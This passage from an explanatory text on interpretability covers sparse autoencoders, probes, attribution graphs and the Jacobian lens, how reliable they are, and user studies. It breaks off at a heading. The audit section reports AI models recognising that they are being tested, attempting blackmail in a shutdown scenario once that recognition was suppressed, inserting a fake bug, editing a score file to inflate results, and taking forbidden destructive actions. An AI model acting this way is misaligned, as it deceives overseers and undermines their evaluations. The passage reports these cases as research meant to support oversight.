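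Cammarata disputes this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. He blames the confusing units in InceptionV1 on design flaws in its later layers and on weak tools for viewing the units. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. He says 99% to 100% of them are after later improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. He also estimates that about 90% of units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function if positive and negative activity count separately. Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers it an important update but warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with the far lower figures from earlier work on language models. If Cammarata is right, researchers can often study a network's own units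 and will have less need for the method described next.

### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the general form:

z = f(h)

ĥ = b + Dz

Here h is the list of values at one place in the model, and z is a list of feature strengths, usually much longer than h and mostly zeros. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, b is a constant, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. In the example above, D would have the three directions as its columns, and z for the pregnant patient would be (0, 1, 0). Training adjusts f, D and b to minimise the average of

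‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, Ω(z), penalizes using many features, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The most common penalty is the sum of the feature strengths, which makes the autoencoder underestimate them. If a feature's true strength is 1 and its direction has length 1, the loss for an estimate z is (1 − z)² + λz, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so when λ is 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. A variant called TopK avoids this error by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the others to zero.

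Neither version rewards features for being meaningful. Suppose many patients in the data were pregnant and had a fracture. The autoencoder could represent each of them with two features of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or with a single feature of strength 1 for the combination, for a penalty of λ. Researchers therefore treat a feature's name as a hypothesis and test it as Korznikov and colleagues tested their descriptions of units, by checking whether it predicts the feature's activity on new texts, including near misses. For "penicillin allergy", a near miss might be a note that a patient tolerates penicillin well.

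By mid-2024 this approach worked on a commercial language model. Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026). Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Others concerned deception, bias or power-seeking. The researchers could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening features.

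### Probes and interventions

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can use a simpler tool. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ turns the sum into a probability. The developer of the hospital group's X-ray network could record one layer's activity for 2,000 films, half of them from portable scanners. The developer could then train a probe to identify the type of scanner from the activity for 1,500 films and test it on the other 500. If the probe were right 98% of the time, the layer would contain that information, though the network might not use it.

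A trained probe takes very little computing power, so a developer can run it continuously. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). Goodfire proposes using them to detect this behaviour in real time.

To find out whether the network uses the scanner information, the developer has to intervene. If w has length 1, the edit

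h′ = h − (w·h)w

removes the part of the activity that the probe reads, and the network then finishes its calculation from h′. Suppose a missed film of a collapsed lung had scored 0.64. If the edit raises the score to 0.75, and removing a random direction hardly changes it, the scanner signal was keeping that film below the threshold of 0.7. Here the developer has removed a value. Researchers can also strengthen one, which they call steering, or replace it with the value from another input, which they call patching.

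The equivalent edit for a sparse autoencoder changes the feature strengths from z to z′:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that researchers should not simply give the network the autoencoder's edited reconstruction, b + Dz′, because this would also delete everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Researchers could not then tell whether the edit or the deletion had changed the output. Even an edit that avoids this problem shows only the effect of that edit, because an artificial value can activate a route that the network does not normally use, and redundancy can hide a real cause, as in deletion tests.

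Patching let researchers trace circuits, which are groups of network parts that together produce a behaviour. In a well-known early study, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Some parts of the network detect that John appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name. The circuit explains how a small model handles one sentence pattern, and the researchers traced it largely by hand.

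### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one place but leaves out how the model calculates what comes next. A transcoder imitates that calculation. It receives a layer's input x, and training makes it reproduce the layer's output y through a few active features:

‖y − b − D f(x)‖² + λ Ω(z), with z = f(x)

In March 2025 Anthropic used transcoders to trace whole paths through a model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on an 18-layer language model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They replaced the ordinary units in all its layers with a transcoder that had 30 million features. They kept the model's attention, which moves information from one word to another, and reused its original pattern for each prompt. They added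 an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the model's.

For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of features linked by how much each contributes to the next. Because the attention pattern is held fixed, a direct contribution is the feature's strength times a weight. If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 2 and its link to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.6, "Dallas" adds 1.2 to "Texas". A program calculates the links and drops those that hardly affect the output. Researchers then group related features by hand.

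One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut also skips the "Texas" step. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, and it output other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". The model therefore used the state as an intermediate step, although it never wrote "Texas".

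Another graph helps explain why language models sometimes invent facts. In conversations, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the group stayed active, and the model replied that it could not find such a person. The researchers then activated the features for known answers, and the model named a sport, apparently at random. They needed quite strong edits to get such effects, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

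Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model computes.

### Tracing a suggested diagnosis

The same study includes a few medical cases. In one, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked for one other symptom to check, the model answered with visual disturbances. It then wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

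The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active before the model answered. In the graph, these features received most of their input from the features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure. They activated features for further signs of the disease, including visual problems. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

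This test goes further than the deletion tests on written reasons because the researchers changed the suspected reason itself and left the patient's description unchanged. The result supports the model's written explanation.

In a second case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph had features for heart failure, with inputs from the swelling and the breathlessness. It also had features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, but the listed symptoms contributed little to these. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two conditions. They describe the medical cases as simple, textbook examples, and warn that their tools do not make it safe to trust such answers without a human expert.

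### Concepts that a model could put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that the activity in a layer makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in its activity h affects the activity in the final layer, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

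J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ)

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the model's own table for turning final activity into word scores, norm rescales the values, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging across texts leaves mainly the general meaning of the activity, whereas a result from a single text would mix that meaning with how the activity is used in that text.

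For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen alternatives. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the alternative in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

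These word directions never explain more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but they account for much of that activity's influence on reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues also located the intermediate concepts with a different method, then split each one into the part that the lens can express and the part that it cannot. Swapping the first part changed the answer to the intended one on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the second part.

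Some behaviour does not depend on the internal representations that the lens reads. The researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these representations. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. As the researchers acknowledge, an assessor who uses the lens to look for harmful plans could therefore miss misbehaviour that has become routine for the model. The lens can also show only concepts that fit in a single token, so "chest pain" would appear at best as two separate entries.

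### Translating internal activity into sentences

Other methods describe a network's internal activity in whole sentences. Some developers train a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Developers need training examples whose correct answers they already know, which limits what the oracle can learn.

A natural language autoencoder describes a network's internal activity in words. The one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) consists of two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives an activity vector h and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct h. The two are trained together to minimise the squared difference between h and the reconstruction, so descriptions that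 preserve more information about h score better.

The researchers measure quality as the share of the variation in h that the reconstruction captures. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The copies started at about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on ordinary text summaries and later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training does not require the descriptions to be true. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might wrongly claim that the text mentions a particular king. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activity at the end of the previous line already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse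 in the description, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

### What pre-release audits found

Anthropic has used these methods to examine models before release and reports the results in the system cards that accompany new models. One of the methods' main uses is to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test could behave worse in real use, and testers would not discover this from its test behaviour alone. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes experiments that suppress the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness.

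Gurnee and colleagues later ran such an experiment on Sonnet 4.5 with their lens. In the test scenario, the model works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. In 180 ordinary runs, the model never attempted blackmail, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most of the edited runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. The model would have received a perfect score on the behavioural test alone. However, customers don't use the edited network, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often the released model would attempt blackmail.

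Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, using activation oracles, attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and natural language autoencoders. The natural language autoencoders helped to explain why early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, a fault that ordinary testing had already revealed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoders' descriptions suggested the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

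The Jacobian lens also gave information about intent in other records from the same audit. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's code and decided to insert a fake one. The lens listed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" before any word about deception appeared in the model's text. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens listed "manipulation" while the model typed the false figures. A tester can see both actions in the records, and the listed words make an innocent mistake less likely. The word "panic" shows only that the model's activity favoured that word and does not establish that the model felt anything.

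Anthropic monitored the training of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a similar way. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of outside notes on that model's system card, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Another page of the notes, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that regularly sampled training transcripts and checked them for features linked to deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness. Natural language autoencoders also revealed the model's unwritten reasoning about how graders would score its work.

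In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The model's internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions while it carried them out. Teaching a model which actions are forbidden may therefore achieve little if it already represents them as forbidden.

Anthropic ran these audits on its own models with its own methods. Outsiders without the weights cannot repeat the audits, but they can try some of the methods on public models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

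Audits of this kind have also changed Anthropic's research. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team used to work mainly towards a full account of how networks function. It now prioritises research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as tracing the causes of misbehaviour and catching harmful intentions that a model does not write down. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

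## How far findings about internal workings can be relied on

Suppose the supplier of the hospital group's X-ray network reports that it found features for lungs, ribs and fluid in the network's internal activity, but none for the type of scanner. The hospitals probably can't repeat the examination, but they can ask how closely the supplier's tools match the network, whether a second analyst would find the same features, whether a simpler test would work as well, and how much the examination left out. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from language models.

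### Does the replacement match the model?

Named features usually come from a replacement network, such as a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, that stands in for part of the model. Developers normally check that the replacement agrees with the original on ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested what happens when the text is reworded. In one example, a sentence activates features for "culture" in the sense of growing a pathogen. After one word is replaced with a synonym, the strongest features are for workplace culture instead. An auditor relying on these features would block the original sentence but allow the reworded one.

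The researchers used models from five open families and three degrees of rewording. They replaced one word with a synonym from a lexical database, replaced every content word before a target word, or had a language model rewrite the sentence around the target word. They then compared the 20 most active features before (A) and after (B):

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If ten of the 20 features stay the same, the two sets contain 30 different features and the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. These are some of the results for the layer with the lowest overlap:

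| Replacement network | One synonym | All earlier content words | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

An overlap of 0.27 means eight or nine of the 20 features remain, and 0.05 means about two. GPT-2's autoencoder did worst of the nine replacement networks. For the transcoder on the same model, about 16 features remained after a single word was replaced with a synonym. Other rewordings might lower any of these figures.

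If swapping one word changes the features, that does not prove the replacement network is wrong, because the model's own computation may have changed. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the one-word swaps. A high overlap between the features before and after a swap is not proof that the network is right, since an autoencoder that showed the same harmless features for every input would get the maximum score of 1.

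Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the mismatch directly. For an autoencoder that rewrites the activity h as ĥ, they looked for the smallest δ such that

|hᵢ − ĥᵢ| ≤ δ

for every value i and every h in a region around the original sentence's activity that includes the activity for its rewordings. A verifier proves an upper limit on δ, and a search for bad inputs gives a lower one. On GPT-2 both limits rose in the later layers, arguably to a point where the researchers think the features no longer allow a meaningful interpretation.

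When the researchers retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer to penalise the mismatch across the whole region, the proven limit fell by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used 81% fewer features at a time, 13.9 on average. Even so, they could guarantee that just 2 to 3 of the original top 20 features would survive every rewording in the region, though more may do so. Because the retrained autoencoder follows the model much more closely, they attribute the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself. Their proofs cover one layer at a time, and they cannot yet link them into a proof for a whole model.

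Readable labels are weak evidence that an explanation matches a network's internal workings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights received interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks. Some saliency maps also looked similar for trained and randomised networks. An assessor can ask the supplier to repeat its analysis on a randomised copy of the network and show that the results differ.

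Artificial data allow a stricter test because researchers know the true features in advance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in one such test. The result depends heavily on the set-up. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another artificial test in which an autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4% when it could use 50. Researchers have no list of true features for a real network, so they can't check which setting is right in this way.

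### Would another analyst find the same thing?

Two analysts who train the same kind of autoencoder on the same model can get different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between training runs. With an autoencoder of 131,000 features on part of the open model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. Features varied more between runs with the TopK variant than with the version that uses the ordinary sparsity penalty.

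The features that do recur are the more important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions, while unstable ones contributed little and mostly responded to rare details of wording. As a group, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity from run to run.

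One reason may be that some concepts can't be represented by a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the language model Mistral-7B arranges the months in a ring. Two directions together can reproduce every point on a ring exactly. An autoencoder that can use only one direction at a time needs at least 16 directions to reproduce every point to within 10% of the ring's radius, and at least 32 to come within 5%. The researchers selected 77 features of a standard autoencoder that responded to month names. Two training runs could divide the same ring at different points, so an analyst comparing the resulting features would find few matches. The paper's method instead learns groups of directions, which reduces the splitting but reconstructs the model's activity less accurately.

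An assessor can ask the supplier to train several autoencoders and rely only on the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues combined features from several runs into a more stable autoencoder that explained as much of the activity as before.

Analysts who agree on a network's features may still disagree about its algorithm. Suppose a network should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. It could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Alternatively, it could check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods give the right output in all four cases. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. The researchers found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and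 several interpretations of a single circuit. Several algorithms also passed tests in which the researchers intervened on the network. These results cover only tiny networks, but there is no obvious reason why a larger network would have fewer explanations.

A well-designed intervention can rule out some of the alternatives. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between showing that a part matters and showing what it does. In their example, temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden loss had also disturbed other regions. Similarly, when researchers remove one part of a language model, later parts can partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the work of the removed part with the response of the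 rest.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a part of the network is supposed to compute and predicting which other values should and should not change when that part is altered. If the supplier claims that a feature lowers scores on films from portable scanners, removing the feature should raise those scores and leave scores on other films unchanged.

Researchers have reported that the steps of a network's algorithm can stay fairly constant across training and model size, even when different parts of the network carry them out. A claim about the steps is therefore more likely to hold for a retrained network than a claim about a particular feature. The supplier would still have to test it on each new version.

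### Does it beat a simpler method?

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical safety task, detecting harmful requests to the open language model Gemma 2 9B. Some of these requests were disguised with a jailbreak, which is text written to get round a model's safeguards. The team also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous sentence contains. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with different jailbreaks and disguises.

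An ordinary linear probe, the small classifier described earlier, was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar requests. The team had expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to do better on these requests, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns, but it did worse. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

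The autoencoder also helped the team discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket, and they corrected this before running the comparison. Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were still worth having but unlikely to transform the field, and made research on them a lower priority. They said this experiment alone would not have changed their direction, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results.

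*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that adding autoencoders to a set of simpler detectors brought no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they built a strong, simple method for comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a comparison of ways to control the language in which a model replies. A direction calculated directly from the model's activity scored 84.5, while one calculated from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference.

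The researcher Sam Marks objected that DeepMind's experiment did not really test autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a detector based on a few of them more reliable. He preferred tests in which people use their understanding of the features. In his earlier work, analysts removed gender-related features from a classifier that read people's biographies, without needing examples labelled for gender. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. A member of the DeepMind team replied that if a simple probe can detect harmful intent and an autoencoder cannot, that counts against the autoencoder, whatever the reason.

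Both sides accept that autoencoders can suggest things nobody thought to look for. For the hospital group, this suggests using a probe when the concern is already known, such as the type of scanner. A supplier can use an autoencoder to search for other concerns, then test each one with a probe and an intervention.

### What did the analysis leave out?

An autoencoder reproduces only part of a network's activity. Smith and colleagues found that a probe trained on an autoencoder's reconstruction was significantly worse at recognising unfamiliar harmful requests than one trained on the original activity. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information about harmful intent, which a safety monitor needs.

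Researchers may not yet have found most of a model's features. Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the roughly 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most about 3% of the total.

An existing feature can also fail to activate when its concept is present. Lamsiyah and colleagues call one cause absorption, in which a more specialised feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a "drug allergy" feature might respond to every drug allergy except penicillin, because a separate penicillin feature covers that case. An analyst who watched only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had failed to detect a patient's penicillin allergy.

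Finding a complete circuit is harder still. Even 1,000 parts of a network have about 10³⁰¹ possible subsets, so no program can try them all. A faster program might score each part separately and keep the highest-scoring ones, but it could wrongly discard two parts that do the same job.

A huge number of subsets does not by itself prove that every method must be slow. Computer scientists study that question separately, for example in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a way to find circuits with proven properties, but Ladner and Althoff say this work concerns vision models. They add that methods for tracing circuits in the original network do not yet scale to the leading language models. Researchers therefore trace circuits through replacement networks, which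 introduces the mismatches described above.

Failing to find a dangerous mechanism does not show that there is none. The mechanism may lie in the activity that the autoencoder did not reproduce. It may also be too rare in the training text to have its own feature, or it may never have been active while researchers were examining the model. Even a replacement network that agrees closely with the model on every tested input may have no feature for an unsafe behaviour.

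A positive finding is easier to check than a negative one. If a probe can identify the type of scanner from the X-ray network's activity, the supplier was wrong to suggest that the network lacks this information. If the probe fails, the network may still hold the information in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

### Full reverse engineering or useful partial understanding

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to close these gaps. Some want to understand networks completely, down to the algorithms they carry out. Others accept partial understanding and judge it by what it allows people to do. These two orientations have drawn the most direct dispute, but Barez and colleagues count six, including studying how networks develop during training and trying to have models interpret themselves.

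Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) argues for judging interpretability research by its usefulness. The team regretted spending much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct a network's internal activity more accurately. Nobody could say how much a smaller error helped, and the team learned far more once it tried practical tasks. It now chooses a problem, finds a measurable task that represents it, and tries the simplest method first.

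The main example is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was in a test. No method, including autoencoders, worked better than using a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The researchers understood little of what happened inside the model, but they made a test that had stopped working useful again. Marks similarly argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

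The DeepMind team also thinks complete understanding is still far out of reach. Features overlap across layers as well as within them, and the error in autoencoders shows no sign of disappearing. Today's models also use long chains of reasoning and software tools, so their behaviour depends on many runs of the network instead of one. Neel Nanda, a team member, considered the most ambitious version of the project "probably dead" in 2025, according to a summary by the interviewer Robert Wiblin.

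Success on a practical task can also mislead. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie. It would score perfectly on an easy benchmark but miss real deception.

Leo Gao, a co-author of the OpenAI work on sparse language models, defends the larger goal in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, arguing that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to decide between hypotheses that are otherwise hard to tell apart. Deception is the clearest case, because a deceptive model may behave just like an honest one whenever people are watching. Partial tools might catch such a model, but only a nearly complete account could show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving people. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that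 neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed and built them.

This side can also cite progress. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the sparse models' circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss. The researchers also trained sparse models together with "bridges" that convert activity to and from an existing ordinary model, which might eventually help to explain that model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain what many individual weights in sparse models do across all the training data. This is not true of ordinary models, which are the kind companies sell. The DeepMind team sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

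Amodei set the best-known deadline in his 2025 essay, where he gave Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the goal to a brain scan that would reveal deception, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. He bet strongly that such a scan would work reliably on very advanced AI within five to ten years.

Anthropic's audits have since found problems that behaviour alone did not reveal, but successes alone can't show that a method detects most problems. Testing that requires planting known faults and counting how many the auditors find. Amodei describes an early exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden fault and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise involved only one planted fault, so it does not give a detection rate. Anthropic's own interpretability team also no longer has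 a full account of networks as its main goal.

Barez and colleagues say that methods for understanding models have lagged behind what the models can do, and that it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. Their open problems include incompleteness, scale and resistance to deliberate attack. They also list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of the research. They present the study of internal mechanisms as one method among many, to be combined with behavioural tests.

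In 2025, Amodei himself opposed a legal duty to carry out such scans because it was unclear what a law should require of companies. He proposed instead that the law require them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

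## Testing explanations on the people who must use them

Anthropic's auditors can spend weeks on one model, but a radiologist, a pilot or a benefits officer gets an explanation with a single output and has to act on it. Even a faithful explanation is no use to these people if their decisions are no better with it than without it. To find out whether it helps, developers have to run an experiment with people like those who will use the system.

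### Four conditions and known errors

The experiment measures the accuracy of the person alone, the model alone, the person with the model's answer, and the person with both the answer and its explanation. Many evaluators show only that people do better with the system than without it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies of this kind. In one, people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the help of a model and its explanations, which was still below the 87.0% that the model scored alone.

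The test cases must include known model errors, because otherwise the best strategy is to accept all of the model's advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice was correct, so merely persuasive explanations would have worked just as well.

People can also make the same mistake as a model without having seen its answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. When the AI's wrong diagnosis was hidden, physicians gave it in 19 of 47. Attributing all 29 errors to the AI would have greatly overstated its influence, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

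Testers can separate the two by recording each person's answer before and after they see the advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies this to people who monitor drones for cyberattacks. In simplified form, the two measures are:

reliance on correct advice = (wrong first answers corrected after correct advice) / (all wrong first answers followed by correct advice)

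self-reliance = (correct first answers kept after wrong advice) / (all correct first answers followed by wrong advice)

A drop in self-reliance is a sign of over-reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. A good explanation raises the rate at which people reject wrong answers or the rate at which they accept correct ones, without lowering the other.

Another check is to give some users a false explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons attached to recommended insulin doses without telling the clinicians. If shuffled reasons increase clinicians' confidence as much as real ones do, the increase does not depend on the explanation's content.

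### What overall accuracy can hide

In this invented example, radiologists decide whether each of 1,000 films shows a collapsed lung. The model is right on 850 films and wrong on 150.

| Condition | Correct when the model is right | Correct when the model is wrong | Overall accuracy | Errors shared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 680 of 850 (80%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 78.5% | 45 |
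| Model alone | 850 of 850 (100%) | 0 of 150 (0%) | 85.0% | 150 |
| Radiologist with answer | 765 of 850 (90%) | 75 of 150 (50%) | 84.0% | 75 |
| Radiologist with answer and explanation | 816 of 850 (96%) | 51 of 150 (34%) | 86.7% | 99 |

The explanation raises the radiologists' overall accuracy by 2.7 points, making them more accurate than the model. But they also accept more of the model's answers whether right or wrong, including 51 more correct answers and 24 more errors. If accepting an error is more than about 2.1 times as harmful as rejecting a correct answer, the explanation makes patients worse off.

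The result also depends on the mix of cases. If the model were wrong on half the films, the same explanation would lower accuracy from 70% to 65%. Testers should therefore report the two rates separately. This explanation would fail the hospital group's test of use because radiologists reject fewer of the model's errors with it than without it.

A test with so many errors may make radiologists more alert than usual. The hospital group could instead plant a few errors in each of many ordinary sessions, which takes longer but is closer to normal work.

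### Readable models and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the formula's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

People who saw a formula with just two features were best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of a hidden eight-feature formula, although they would have been more accurate if they had accepted the predictions.

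The researchers then showed participants a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who could not. The second and fourth experiments had the same result, but the third, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, did not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants about the unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

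This limits what a purchaser can expect from Rudin's readable models. The researchers designed the misleading apartment by reading the formula's weights, much as Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern by reading their model. Reading a model can help a developer predict where it will fail, but a user may still miss the failure in a particular case. But the participants were not property experts, and a doctor using a familiar model might do better.

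### Explanations that persuade

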